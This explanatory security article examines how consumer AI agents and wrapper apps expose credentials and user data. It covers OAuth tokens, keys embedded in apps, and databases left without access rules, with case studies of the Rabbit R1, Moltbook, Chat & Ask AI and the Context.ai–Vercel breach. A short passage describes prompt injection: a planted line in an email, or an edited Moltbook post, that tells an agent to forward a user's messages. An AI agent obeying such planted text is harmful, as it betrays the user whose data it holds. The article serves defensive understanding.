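# How consumer AI agents leak credentials and user data, and what would contain it

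## What an AI agent holds on its user's behalf

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and then carries them out through other services, for example by searching a mailbox, editing a document or booking a flight. Many consumer agents are wrapper products, which are apps or services that rely on another company's AI model, reached over the internet, for their main function. The vendor, which sells the product, builds the interface and the connections to outside accounts, and pays a firm such as OpenAI or Anthropic for the model.

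Each of those outside services requires every request to include a secret, a string of characters that the service accepts as proof of permission. A working agent therefore accumulates secrets, some belonging to the vendor and others representing the user, and the user rarely sees more than one of them.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose Dana has connected her Google account to a wrapper product and types "find the invoice in my mail and add it to my calendar". Products differ internally, but a plausible design works like this.

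1. Dana's browser sends the sentence to the vendor's server together with a session token. She signed in that morning with a password and a code from her phone. The server then gave her browser a random string, and the browser attaches it to every request so that she need not sign in again.
2. The server hands the job to a separate agent program, which has to call the vendor's own systems to read Dana's settings and report progress. It does so with a platform token, a secret that a product issues to its own users or agents so that it can recognise them. Dana may hold one too, if she has linked the product to a script or a second app.
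3. The agent program sends Dana's sentence to the model company, with a list of the tools the model may ask for: search mail, read a message, create an event. This request carries the vendor's provider key, the secret string with which a product or user pays for and calls a model company's service. In the simplest arrangement one key serves every customer.
4. The model's reply is a request to search the mailbox for "invoice". The agent program passes the search to Google with an access token, gets the matching messages back, and sends their text to the model. The model picks out the amount and the due date and replies with a request for a calendar event, which again goes to Google with an access token.
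5. If the access token has run out, the vendor's server obtains another with a longer-lived refresh token and with the client secret, which identifies the product itself to Google.

Dana did not type any of the six secrets in this chain. Her mail also went through the vendor's server to the model company and back, and any log along the way may contain a copy.

### Permission without a password

People used to let a product into their mailbox by giving it the password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, listed the problems with this approach. The product has to store the password, typically in clear text, and has access to the whole account with no time limit. The owner cannot revoke one product's access without changing the password for all of them, and a break-in at any one of them exposes everything the password protects. According to *Back to the Future*, a post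 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, people still commonly give agents their own login details, after which a service may struggle to tell the agent from the person.

OAuth, the standard Hardt edited, replaces the shared password with an OAuth grant, which is a user's recorded permission for one service to act on their account at another. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes OAuth as the main way consumers delegate authority to agents that access their email, social media or financial data.

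Before any user arrives, the vendor registers its product with Google and receives a public client ID and a client secret, which Zebarjadi (2025), in *Usability and safety updates to Google Auth Platform*, compares to a password for an app. When Dana presses "connect my mail", the product redirects her browser to a Google page and sends the scope it wants, which is the list of actions the future token will permit, such as reading mail or editing files. Google asks Dana for her password and second factor, so the vendor sees neither. Dana then accepts or refuses the requested permissions on a consent screen. Signing in to a product with a Google account looks much the same but grants far less. According to Google's *How user authorization works*, the scopes for plain sign-in cover only things like an email address and a profile.

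If Dana accepts, Google sends her browser back to the product with an authorization code. The vendor's server sends the code and the client secret directly to Google and receives an access token and usually a refresh token in exchange. This keeps the tokens out of the browser's address line, whose contents can end up in the browser's cache or in a log file (Lodderstedt, 2013, *OAuth 2.0 Threat Model and Security Considerations*). A leaked code does much less harm than a leaked token because it expires quickly and works only once.

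The access token then opens the mailbox, but only for a limited time. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft guide for US federal agencies, recommends that access tokens last no more than an hour. Agents often need longer than that. Dana's might check for new invoices overnight, and South notes that a long task can last longer than its first token. So the vendor keeps the refresh token, which it sends only to Google's authorization server and never to the mailbox, and trades it for a new access token whenever the old one expires. Google's *OAuth 2.0 for Desktop Apps* calls this offline access. It doesn't prompt the user, so the vendor can renew its access while Dana is asleep.

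Renewal can continue until someone stops it. Revoking a secret cancels it so that it stops working, while rotating it replaces it with a new one. Dana can revoke her consent at any time, and Google can revoke the refresh token, but an access token that has already been issued may keep working until it expires. This is a large part of the reason to give access tokens short lifetimes.

Scope limits what the token can do in the meantime. A token for Google's calendar service does not open the user's contacts, and Google advises developers to ask for each permission only when the user needs it, for instance when she presses "Add to Calendar". But a scope permits a whole kind of action. Dana's errand needs one message and one new event, but permission to search her mail will generally let a product read the rest of the mailbox too. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond OAuth*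 with simulated agent requests that kept a permitted action, such as a bank transfer, but changed the amount or the recipient. All of them passed a scope check, which follows almost directly from what a scope is. This limitation matters more for agents than for older software because an agent's next action can depend on text it has just read.

### Why a stolen token gets past the password and the second factor

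Access tokens are usually bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, with no further proof of identity. The holder does not need to prove possession of a cryptographic key (Jones and Hardt, 2012, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage*).

Google asked Dana for her password and second factor on its own login page, then issued a token. From then on, the mail service checks that the token is genuine and unexpired and that its scope covers the request. Hardt states that the standard gives the mail service no way to confirm that the client presenting a token is the client that received it. Someone who copies the token after login therefore needs neither the password nor the second factor, so strengthening either would not have helped Dana. The thief's request also looks to Google like another request from the product.

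The session token in Dana's browser generally has the same weakness, and so does the provider key. NIST notes that API keys, which include provider keys, do not prove identity, let anyone who has them call the service, and typically grant broad access. The refresh token is somewhat harder to abuse because Google issued it to one registered product, so a thief normally needs that product's client secret as well. This helps only if the vendor stores the two separately, and the vendor's server still has to use them in the same request. The protection is weaker still for software that people install on their own devices, because the client secret ships inside the program and Google does not regard it as a secret there.

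### Secrets that a service checks and secrets that it presents

What a thief gains by copying a vendor's database depends on what the vendor has to do with each secret in it.

The vendor issued the platform token, so its server only needs to check that an incoming token matches the one issued. It can do this without keeping the token, by storing a one-way hash of it instead. A one-way hash turns any text into a short fingerprint that is always the same for the same text and that nobody can practically reverse. The server hashes whatever arrives with the next request and compares the result with the stored fingerprint. Someone who copies the table of fingerprints can't use them as tokens, because the server would hash a submitted fingerprint again and find no match. SecureAuth's *Client secrets* describes how this login-software company hashes the client secrets it issues and lets customers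 read one only when they create or rotate it.

Hashing protects a secret only if nobody can guess it. Lodderstedt recommends random tokens of at least 128 bits, which have far too many possible values to try. Passwords that people choose are easier to guess, since a thief can hash a dictionary of likely ones and look for matches. Services therefore add random characters, called a salt, to each password before hashing it, which makes the dictionary attack more laborious but still possible.

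The vendor can't protect its copy of the refresh token this way. Google will not accept a fingerprint, so the vendor must send the token itself, perhaps weeks later, and has to store it in a form its server can recover. The same holds for the provider key. Lodderstedt advises strong encryption where a server needs the readable secret, and encryption does protect against a thief who gets only the table, say from a misplaced backup. But the vendor's running server must still be able to decrypt the entries, so a thief who controls that server, or who finds the decryption key beside the data, can read them all.

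| Secret | Who presents it | Who checks it | Can the vendor keep only a hash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's password for the product | Dana | Vendor | Yes, with a salt |
| Session token | Dana's browser | Vendor | Yes |
| Platform token | Dana's agent or script | Vendor | Yes |
| Provider key | Vendor | Model company | No |
| Client secret | Vendor | Google | No |
| Access token | Vendor | Google's mail and calendar services | No |
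| Refresh token | Vendor | Google's authorization server | No |

Whether a token can be stored as a hash depends on how its holder uses it. Google only checks Dana's refresh token, so it could store a hash, but the vendor must keep the full token. Even if the vendor stores only a hash of a platform token, pasting the token into another program's settings file creates a readable copy.

### Blast radius

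The blast radius of a theft is everything an attacker can reach with one stolen secret or one breached system. If a thief tricks Dana out of her Google password, he gets one account, or none if the second factor holds. But a thief who copies the vendor's store of refresh tokens for 10,000 users, along with the client secret, can open all 10,000 mailboxes without needing a password or second factor, however careful Dana has been.

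The damage grows with the number of grants, the scope of each, and the time before someone revokes them. If the same 10,000 grants covered only calendars, the thief could not read any mail. A stolen copy of the store would be useless after an hour if the vendor had kept only one-hour access tokens and no refresh tokens.

Lodderstedt drew the same contrast in 2013, noting that a break-in at a web application exposes every refresh token on the site, whereas a leak from a program on someone's own device typically affects only that person. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends that threat model to newer uses of OAuth. Thefts from a vendor's store do happen. Context.ai (2026) reported in *Security Update* that an intruder had likely taken OAuth tokens belonging to some consumer users of its AI office suite.

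### Attacks that leave the vendor's store alone

Prompt injection is text planted in something an AI agent reads, which the agent follows as if its user had written it. The invoice in Dana's mailbox might contain a line telling the agent to forward her last fifty messages to a stranger. This attack can work without any token leaving its store, because the agent forwards the messages using its own valid permissions.

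A skill is an add-on for an AI agent that combines written instructions with program code. Whoever writes one can therefore steer the model and run software alongside it, with access to any secrets the agent can read.

An infostealer is malware that copies passwords, tokens and files from an infected computer. Bearer tokens are good targets because a copied token works on the thief's machine as it did on the owner's. According to NIST, people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs.

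### Where the secrets sit

The secrets behind a request like Dana's, and behind its common variations, sit in five places.

1. **App code and database.** This covers the vendor's program, including the part that runs in every visitor's browser, and the database behind it. Session tokens, platform tokens and users' conversations belong in the database. A provider key ends up in the code when a developer writes it there.
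2. **The vendor's store of user grants.** Here the vendor keeps the refresh tokens for every account its users have connected, all of them recoverable by necessity.
3. **Pooled provider keys.** A vendor or user who pays for several models may collect the keys in one console, or in a model gateway, a service that stores provider keys for many models and passes requests on to them.
4. **The user's computer.** Some agents run there instead of on a vendor's server, and their tokens then lie in local files.
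5. **The model's prompts and logs.** Whatever the agent program includes in its requests reaches the model company and may stay in log files: the text of Dana's mail, or a key that she once pasted into the chat. A credential broker, a trusted component that holds secrets and adds them to outgoing requests so that the agent never sees them, can keep tokens out of the prompt, but the mail has to go in if the model is to find the invoice.

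## Keys in app code and databases without access rules

A vendor's program runs partly on the vendor's servers and partly on users' devices, as an app or as code that a web page loads. The vendor controls who can read the files on its servers, but the owner of a device can open the program's files there, watch it run and change it. An attacker can therefore download the app and study his own copy without access to anyone else's phone.

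Exposure matters most for the provider key, which gives an app access to a model company's service. A developer can avoid running a server by writing this key into the app and calling the model company directly. Every copy of the app then contains the same key, and anyone who extracts it can use the model at the vendor's expense.

### Why a key in an app or web page does not stay secret

The easiest way to get an app's keys is to read them in its code. Oversecured, which sells software for scanning mobile apps, describes an Android chatbot whose code contains an OpenAI token and a private key for Google Cloud. Anyone who downloads the app can extract both with a standard decompiler, a program that approximately reconstructs an app's source code.

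Some developers scramble the key, or split it into pieces that the app joins when it starts, which slows down anyone reading the file. But the app still has to send the complete key to the model company with each request, and the phone's owner can read what the phone sends. Gao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Your Key is Mine*, tested iPhone apps by installing a certificate on their own phones that let a recording program decrypt the traffic. They then typed a set prompt into each app and looked for keys in the requests. Without seeing any source code, they reported leaks in 52 of the 203 apps that called a language model. Encrypting the connection didn't prevent this, because it protects traffic from strangers on the network, and the phone's owner controls one end of the connection. An app can refuse certificates it does not recognise, but that check also runs on the owner's device, where the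 owner may be able to disable it.

A browser downloads a site's code to run it, so any visitor can read that code. Developers often put keys in it by accident. *Keys on Doormats* (2026), a study of exposed keys from 14 service providers, traced the vast majority of leaks to the build, the step in which a tool packs a site's code into the files that browsers load. Even if a developer follows good practice and keeps a key in a separate settings file, the build tool may copy its value into the packed files. A scan of the source code then misses the key, which appears only on the live site.

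In *LM-Scout*, Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues (2025) found a different cause on Android, where some of the software kits that developers use to connect to a model require the key to be inside the app and offer no secure alternative. Attackers can also remove restrictions that the app itself enforces, such as a daily message limit, by altering their own copy of the app.

A key in a shipped app is also awkward to cancel. The vendor can rotate it in a minute, but every installed copy still contains the old key and stops working until its user updates, so a vendor with many users has a reason to delay.

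### Keeping the provider key on the server

The sound design puts a server between the app and the model company. For Dana's request it works like this.

1. Dana signs in, and the vendor's server gives her app a short-lived token that identifies her.
2. The app sends her sentence and the token. It does not choose the model or supply the product's standing instructions.
3. The server checks the token and Dana's usage so far. It then adds the instructions, the settings and the provider key, and calls the model company.
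4. The server passes the reply back to the app.

The app now holds only Dana's own token. A thief who copies it can act as Dana until it expires or the vendor revokes it, but he can't exceed her allowance or use the token to act as any other customer. The vendor can rotate the provider key without changing anything on customers' phones. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend the same division, in which the app accepts only the user's query and everything else stays on the server.

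The third step has to include a check on who is sending the request. If the server forwards every request, a stranger can run up the vendor's bill without knowing the key. Of the 52 leaking apps that Gao and colleagues counted, 34 exposed the model without authentication, and 18 called the model company directly with a key inside the app.

Many small teams start without a server, presumably because they don't want to run one. Mintoumba (2026), in *Why You Should Never Embed Your Gemini API Key in Client Code*, writes that a web developer's first instinct is usually to call Google's Gemini model straight from the browser. He recommends Firebase AI Logic instead, a Google service that relays the app's requests to Gemini so the key doesn't have to be in the page. Products that stream live speech sometimes need a direct connection to the model company to avoid delay. The vendor's server can then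 get a temporary token from the model company and pass it to the app, so a thief would get only a few minutes of use.

### The Rabbit R1: keys in the company's own code

A key that never reaches a user's device can still leak with the server's code. In late April 2024 the startup Rabbit launched the R1, a $199 pocket device that answers spoken questions. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Prove Rabbit AI Breach By Sending Email to Us as Admin*, the R1 was essentially an Android app that passed requests to other companies' services. On 16 May 2024 Rabbitude, a group of hackers and developers reverse-engineering and extending the R1, gained access to Rabbit's source code and found working keys in it.

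The group first listed four keys and later disclosed a fifth. Digital Trends' *You may want to stop using the Rabbit R1* explains what the first four were for and what someone could do with the ElevenLabs key.

| Key | What Rabbit used it for | What a holder could do |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Turning replies into speech | Read every past reply, change or delete voices, replace words in replies, crash the service behind all R1s |
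| SendGrid | Sending email | Read the history of sent mail, send mail from Rabbit's addresses |
| Azure | An older speech service | Use the service as Rabbit |
| Yelp | Looking up reviews | Use the service as Rabbit |
| Google Maps | Looking up places | Use the service as Rabbit |

The ElevenLabs key was the worst of these because it gave access to the text of Rabbit's past replies to users. Rabbit sent each reply to ElevenLabs for conversion into speech, ElevenLabs kept a history, and the key had full privileges over the account. A reply could reveal, for example, that a user had asked about a medical appointment. A key that could only produce speech would not have given access to that history. The SendGrid key gave access to a complete record of emails from Rabbit's domain, including internal spreadsheets.

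The keys still worked on 25 June, when Rabbitude published its findings. The group said Rabbit had known for a month and done nothing, while Rabbit said it received notice that day. It is unclear from the public record which account is right, but the YouTuber Coffeezilla, who had reviewed parts of the code, had warned in a May video that malicious people could use it to access every reply.

Rabbit then rotated keys, and R1s stopped working for a few minutes. TechRadar's *Rabbit R1 jailbreakers uncover huge security flaws* reported that Rabbitude had deliberately left the SendGrid key off its first list. That key kept working. Rabbit told reporters that it knew of no compromise of its systems. The researchers promptly emailed 404 Media and other journalists from Rabbit's internal addresses.

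Rotation only helps with secrets that a company knows it has. Rabbit next inventoried its secrets and found more outside AWS Secrets Manager, the Amazon service where it meant to keep them, according to Android Authority's *Thought the Rabbit R1 saga couldn't get worse?* (2024). With this kind of service, developers write only a key's name into the code, and the running server fetches the value. Emily, one of the researchers, told 404 Media that the system Rabbit used to run its servers could already pass keys to a program at start-up, so the company could have kept them out of the code.

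#### Who was at fault

About a month later, Rabbit published its explanation in *penetration test results and security measures to protect data security*. It said that an employee, since dismissed, had leaked the keys to a "hacktivist" group, and that the leak did not result from a breach of its security systems. Rabbit also said that it had already been moving secrets out of its code and that its logs showed no abuse beyond some defamatory emails.

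In 404 Media's *Rabbit Says Breach 'Not Caused by a Breach'*, Emily replied that the source of the leak was a distraction, because the keys should not have been in the code. Her colleague Eva told Gizmodo, in *Rabbit Says Former Employee Handed Hacking Collective the Keys*, that with keys in the code, any employee could have read users' messages, even without an outside breach. Eva declined to discuss the alleged insider, citing legal reasons.

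The two accounts are compatible. An employee may well have leaked the code, and whoever received it also got the keys because Rabbit had stored them there. A vault would not stop an insider who is allowed to open it, but far fewer people need to open a vault than need to read the code. Rabbit's reassurance about its logs is also weaker than it sounds, because a thief with a stolen ElevenLabs key would contact ElevenLabs directly, and the request would appear in that company's records rather than on Rabbit's servers.

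The penetration test also does little to support Rabbit's case. Obscurity Labs, the firm Rabbit hired, ran it from 29 April to 10 May, according to Gizmodo, so it ended before Rabbitude says it obtained the code. The test examined whether an attacker could break out of the automated browser sessions that the R1 used to operate other websites, which is reasonable to test but has little to do with keys in source code.

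#### Whether the keys were on the device

The R1's leaked keys were not stored on the device, though reports are unclear about this and the BeyondMachines write-up places them in source code "on the device". *Jailbreaking RabbitOS* (Howell, 2024) reposts a teardown by someone who had reverse-engineered the R1's app and attested that the device never held the keys, which had allegedly leaked from the server's source code. This fits the product's design, since almost everything the R1 does happens on a server, as *Going Down a Rabbit Hole to Jailbreak the R1* notes.

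Buying an R1 would therefore not have given anyone the keys. The device had a separate flaw that may have added to the confusion. It saved users' responses in its own storage and kept them after logout, so the buyer of a second-hand R1 could have recovered them. Rabbit reduced the logging in July 2024 and added a factory reset.

### When the browser queries the database directly

Some keys belong in a web page. A page with a Google map has to send Google a key, which Google uses mainly to identify the customer's project. Publishing such a key is harmless as long as it gives no access to anything private, but its access can change after it is published. The United Nations University warned in 2026 that Google keys published for services such as Maps could also give access to Gemini. Google began to block exposed keys from Gemini, but had not finished fixing the underlying cause by 19 February.

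Supabase, a company that hosts databases for app developers, also relies on a public key. Traditionally, a browser asks the vendor's server for data, and code on that server determines what to send back. Supabase gives the database a web interface that the browser can query directly, so a developer can launch a product without writing a server. The database then has to control who can see what.

PostgreSQL, the database software that Supabase uses, enforces access rules through row-level security, which attaches a rule to a table and applies it to every request. According to *Hacking Moltbook*, a post by Wiz, which sells cloud security, the public key is safe to expose with these rules in place, but without them it gives full access to anyone who has it.

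Suppose a chat product keeps its users' conversations in a table called `messages`, in which each row has a `user_id` and some text. Two rows belong to Dana and one to another customer, Omar. The developer has not turned on row-level security. The product's own page asks only for the messages of whoever is signed in, so Dana sees two rows, Omar sees one, and nothing looks wrong in testing. But a stranger can copy the public key out of the page and ask for the whole table. These two lines of SQL, the language of such databases, follow the pattern in a notice from Supabase to its customers:

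```sql
alter table messages enable row level security;
create policy "own rows" on messages for select to authenticated using (auth.uid() = user_id);
```

The first line turns protection on, and PostgreSQL then blocks access to every row that no policy allows. The second lets signed-in users read a row if its `user_id` matches their own. The function `auth.uid()` gets their ID from the token Supabase issued at login, so Omar can't get Dana's rows by typing her name into a request.

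| Who asks for the whole table | Before | After line 1 | After both lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger with the public key | 3 rows | 0 rows | 0 rows |
| Omar, signed in | 3 rows | 0 rows | 1 row |
| Dana, signed in | 3 rows | 0 rows | 2 rows |

The policy covers only reading, so Dana can't save a new message until the developer writes another policy for inserting rows. This extra work may tempt a hurried developer to leave access rules off altogether. Supabase also issues a secret key for server use that bypasses these rules. If a developer puts that key in the page by mistake, the policies won't protect the data.

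Row-level security also restricts access by row, not by column. If a table of user profiles holds a public name beside a private token, a rule that lets everyone read profiles will let everyone read the tokens too. The developer has to move the token to another table or revoke access to that column.

### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, which post, comment and vote there on behalf of the people who register them. It drew wide attention in late January 2026. Its founder said publicly that he had written none of its code and that an AI had produced it.

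Wiz's researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and found the address of a Supabase database and its public key in the site's JavaScript. Both are normally visible there. They then requested a few rows from the agents table. With row-level security on, the database should have returned an empty result or an error, but it returned the agents' tokens. Error messages for wrong table names included hints about the right ones, and GraphQL queries helped the researchers map the rest. The database exposed about 4.75 million records in all. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same fault independently.

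The 1.5 million "API keys" in Wiz's headline were Moltbook's own platform tokens, not keys to OpenAI or any other model company. Each token let its holder post and send messages as one agent. The database listed only about 17,000 owners for these agents, an average of about 88 agents per owner, and nothing stopped one person from registering agents in a loop.

The leak of personal data was smaller but harder to undo. Wiz counted 35,000 email addresses and separately mentions 29,631 on a sign-up list for a coming product, without explaining how the two figures overlap. It also found 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained OpenAI keys that agents had sent to one another in plain text. One missing setting at Moltbook therefore put accounts at OpenAI, an unrelated company, at risk.

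Wiz could write to the database as well as read it, and proved this by editing a live post. An attacker could have edited any post on the site. Because other people's agents read those posts, a single edit to a popular one could have planted a prompt injection.

The repair took four rounds, which Wiz lists in Coordinated Universal Time.

| Time (31 January to 1 February 2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:06 | Wiz reports the open table of agents |
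| 23:29 | Fix 1 closes the tables of agents, owners and administrators |
| 00:13 | Fix 2 closes messages, notifications, votes and follows |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that it can still edit posts |
| 00:44 | Fix 3 blocks the editing |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds more open tables, including the sign-up list |
| 01:00 | Fix 4 closes the remaining tables |

A response in under three hours is quick for a weekend night. The fix took several rounds because each table has its own access switch, and reading and writing need separate rules. Closing only the reported tables leaves any other exposed tables open. A database that denied all access by default would not have had these gaps.

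#### What hashing would have changed

Moltbook only had to check the tokens, not present them elsewhere, so it could have stored only a one-way hash of each, as a vendor can with Dana's platform token. Even if the table had been as open as Wiz found it, a thief who copied it would have had 1.5 million hashes that the server would not accept as tokens, provided the original tokens were too long and random to guess.

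The same records held two more secrets, a token for claiming ownership of an agent and a verification code. Both needed the same treatment, but the code in Wiz's sample has only a few random characters, so a thief could guess it by hashing every possibility. Such a code should also expire soon after registration.

Hashing tokens protects less when an attacker can write to the database. Wiz reports that the public key allowed writing to every table, so an attacker could have replaced an agent's stored fingerprint with that of a made-up token, and the server would then have accepted the attacker as that agent. This attack is easier to notice, because the real agent can no longer log in, and the attacker has to make the replacement while the database is still open. Copied plain tokens, by contrast, keep working after the hole is closed, until the site replaces them.

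Hashing would not have protected the emails or the private messages, because the site has to show a message to its recipient. Access rules are the main protection for such data.

### Chat & Ask AI: the same error in Firebase

Chat & Ask AI is a wrapper app that lets users choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its developer, Codeway, claims more than 50 million users. *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that an independent researcher who goes by Harry told 404 Media he could access 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. He extracted only a sample of about a million messages from 60,000 users. The records contained complete chat histories, including some in which users asked how to kill themselves, along with the time of each message and the model that answered.

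The app kept its data in Firebase, Google's service for app developers. Like Supabase, Firebase lets an app query its database without a server in between, and its equivalent of row-level security is a file of Security Rules. *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026), from the security software company Malwarebytes, describes the common mistake of setting these rules to public, which lets anyone with the project's address read, change or delete data. 404 Media gives a slightly different account, in which Firebase by default makes it easy for anyone to become an "authenticated" user, and that status was enough to reach the stored data.

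If 404 Media is right, the flaw was one of comparison. The first of these two rules for a user's chats would leave them open in that way, and the second would not:

```
allow read: if request.auth != null;
allow read: if request.auth.uid == userId;
```

The first rule checks only that the visitor has signed in, which excludes almost nobody on a service where anyone can open an account. The second rule would have been enough to protect both products. It compares the visitor's identity with the owner of the record, as the Supabase policy does with `auth.uid() = user_id`.

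The exposure also included data from Codeway's other apps, and Codeway fixed the problem across all its apps within hours of Harry's report, according to Malwarebytes. Hackers had earlier used the same kind of error to get into the systems of Chattr, an AI hiring assistant for fast-food chains, where they could apparently accept or reject applicants, 404 Media reported. They found the error by scanning AI companies for exposed Firebase credentials. One of the hackers, Eva, later worked on the Rabbit keys.

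### Whether the defaults have changed

Supabase has changed its defaults in steps. In a January 2026 review of its security work, Supabase (2026) acknowledged that row-level security can be complex for developers new to it and described new options, such as switching off the database's web interface when creating a project. On 26 January, five days before Wiz contacted Moltbook, it announced in *Breaking Change* (2026) that new projects would no longer have GraphQL enabled by default. It later gave 18 May as the date for this change.

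The larger change is to the default access for new tables. Until 2026, a new table in the standard part of a Supabase database was automatically reachable through the web interface. Supabase (2026) let new projects turn this off from 28 April, began turning it off by default on 30 May, and set 30 October as the date for applying the change to existing projects. A code change that Coveralls (2026) logged on 10 June brought the same default to the tool developers use to run Supabase on their own computers.

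A developer now has to open each new table with an explicit permission, called a grant. If Moltbook had started under this default, Wiz would have received an error from any table that nobody had opened. But a grant only makes a table reachable, and row-level security still determines which rows are accessible. The error message includes the exact grant statement that will fix it, so a developer in a hurry, or a coding assistant told to remove the error, can paste it in and have an open table again. The new default covers only new tables. For existing ones, Supabase tells owners to run its Security Advisor, a checking tool.

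So the mistake is still possible. Ganglani reported in *Lovable AI Data Leak* (November 2026) that about 4,000 of 159,041 apps made with the app-building tool Lovable were leaking private data. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found broken access control in 64 per cent of 200 apps made largely by AI.

The Google fixes that UNU lists are narrower permissions for new keys made in AI Studio (Google's site for Gemini developers) and automatic blocking of leaked keys. They would not have closed Codeway's database, where the developer still had to write the rule that checks whether a visitor owns the data. Neither 404 Media nor Malwarebytes mentions a comparable change to Firebase's database rules in its account of the Chat & Ask AI leak.

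## Account permissions stored by the AI vendor

Moltbook could have hashed its tokens, but an AI vendor can't hash the refresh tokens that give it access to its users' mailboxes. For Dana's assistant to file invoices while she sleeps, the vendor has to store her refresh token in readable form or pay another company to store it.

### How long a stored grant lasts

The OAuth standard sets no expiry for refresh tokens and describes them only as "typically long-lasting" (Watson 2026, *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration*), though many services have begun to issue shorter-lived ones. According to Google's rules, quoted in the developer forum thread *Refresh Token for Project revoked after certain period*, a refresh token stops working if the user revokes access, if the token goes unused for six months, or if the user changes her password and the token covers Gmail.

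An agent that checks for invoices every night never reaches the six-month limit. If someone tries the product for one afternoon, their grant keeps working for another six months, or longer if the vendor's background jobs keep using it. Former users' grants therefore accumulate unless the vendor removes them. Google's *OAuth 2.0 Policies* require vendors to revoke tokens they no longer need and then delete them. The policies also require vendors to encrypt stored tokens, and Google's *Best Practices* adds that the database holding them should not be reachable from the public internet.

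### Why the store is worth more than any account in it

A thief who copies the vendor's stored permissions gains access to many mailboxes and can choose among them. Most people's mail is of little use to him, but a few users have jobs that give them access to systems that many other people depend on.

Suppose one user in a hundred has such a job. A thief who tricks a random user out of her login has a 1 per cent chance of getting a valuable account. If he copies the grants of *N* users instead, the chance that at least one is valuable is 1 − 0.99^*N*, or about 95 per cent for 300 users. He can probably identify the valuable users afterwards from their email addresses. A startup with a few hundred users can therefore hold very valuable access, though it probably has only a small company's security budget.

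A single permission with a broad scope can also expose many people's data. *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, by Rehme, Piontek and Marx, examined an AI assistant that a large enterprise had put on the public internet. The developers had left the server in debugging mode, so an error page listed the program's settings, including the administrator's password. The administrator's panel then displayed users' live OAuth tokens in plain text. One of those tokens gave access to every profile in the company's directory of millions of accounts. This was a workplace assistant and the researchers sell security consulting, but the developers of a consumer product could make the same ordinary mistakes.

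### The Context.ai breach

Context.ai is a startup that builds AI agents. In June 2025 it launched the AI Office Suite, a consumer product whose agents made presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users who wanted the agents to act in their other applications had to connect those accounts.

Vercel hosts websites and apps for developers. It was not a Context.ai customer, but at least one of its employees had signed up for the Office Suite. Both companies published accounts of the incident on 19 April 2026, Context.ai in its *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026) and Vercel (2026) in a security bulletin that it updated until October.

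| Date | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Context.ai launches the AI Office Suite | Context.ai |
| Not given | A Vercel employee signs up with a work Google account and grants "Allow All" permissions | Context.ai |
| March 2026 | Context.ai finds and stops an intruder in its environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out servers. It hires the security firm CrowdStrike, informs one customer and shuts the product's environment down | Context.ai |
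| Not given | The intruder takes over the employee's Google account, then gets into the employee's Vercel account and reads settings belonging to Vercel's customers | Vercel |
| 19 April 2026 | Vercel names the source of the attack, and Context.ai recognises that the intruder had probably taken consumer users' tokens in March | Both |
| Late April 2026 | Vercel finds a small number of further affected customer accounts | Vercel |
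| 16 October 2026 | Vercel closes the incident | Vercel |

Vercel said the Office Suite's Google connection was the subject of a wider compromise "potentially affecting its hundreds of users across many organizations". Context.ai gave no count and mentioned only "some" consumer users.

#### What the first response missed

Context.ai detected the intruder in March but did not learn until 19 April that they had taken the tokens. It found this out from information supplied by Vercel and its own further investigation. By then, at least 19 days had passed since the intrusion, during which users had no reason to check their Google accounts.

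Shutting down the AWS environment could not protect users whose tokens had been stolen, because Google decides whether a token works, whether or not the vendor's server is running. To cancel the stolen copies, Context.ai would have had to revoke the grants at Google. Its statement lists the environment, the hosting service and "associated resources" as closed but doesn't mention revoking anything. Google's policy called for revocation, because a vendor that has discontinued a product no longer needs access to its users' accounts. Revoking the grants in March would have made the stolen tokens nearly useless from then on. It is unclear whether this would have protected Vercel, since neither company has published when the intruder entered the employee's account.

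If the intruder was still using the grant hours after copying it, he probably had the product's client secret as well as the tokens, most likely from the vendor's own servers. Neither company has confirmed this.

#### From a Google account to Vercel's customers

Vercel wrote that the intruder took over one employee's individual account in Google Workspace, the version of Google's mail and file services for organisations, and used it to get into the same person's Vercel account. Context.ai wrote, less specifically, that the intruder used a token to access "Vercel's Google Workspace", which sounds like access to the whole company.

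The companies haven't explained that second step. *The Vercel Breach* (2026), by the security software company Trend Micro, lists as possibilities a shared login system, passwords found in mail or files, or another connected tool. Composio (2026), which manages account connections for AI products, described one such route after its own breach in May 2026. The intruder had obtained some employees' Gmail tokens and used them to get into side systems that offered magic-link sign-in. With this method, a service emails the user a login link instead of asking for a password, so permission to read someone's mail can be enough to log in to every service that sends such links to that mailbox.

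Once inside Vercel, the intruder targeted environment variables, the settings a hosting platform passes to a program when it starts. Developers usually put secrets there to keep them out of the code. A wrapper product that followed good practice by keeping its provider key on its server rather than on users' phones might well have stored it in a Vercel environment variable.

Vercel let developers mark a variable as sensitive, after which nobody could read its value back, though the running program still received it. Variables were unmarked by default, and their values remained readable in the dashboard. The intruder listed the unmarked variables and decrypted them. Trend Micro describes these variables as unencrypted and cites Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, but Rauch had said that Vercel encrypts all variables. Vercel's own use of the word "decrypt" fits his statement. Encryption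 made little difference here, because the system was built to decrypt the values for anyone with the right internal access.

Vercel has not published the number of customers affected. Trend Micro estimates that a typical project has 10 to 30 variables, which would mean 500 to 1,500 secrets for a company with 50 projects, but gives no source for the estimate. One Vercel customer, Andrey Zagoruiko, reported that OpenAI warned him on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's announcement, about a leaked key that he said existed only in Vercel. His report is the best public evidence that the secrets spread beyond Vercel, and it suggests that a thief had already used or published a provider key from the store. It is one person's account, however, and it doesn't show that Vercel knew of the breach at that point.

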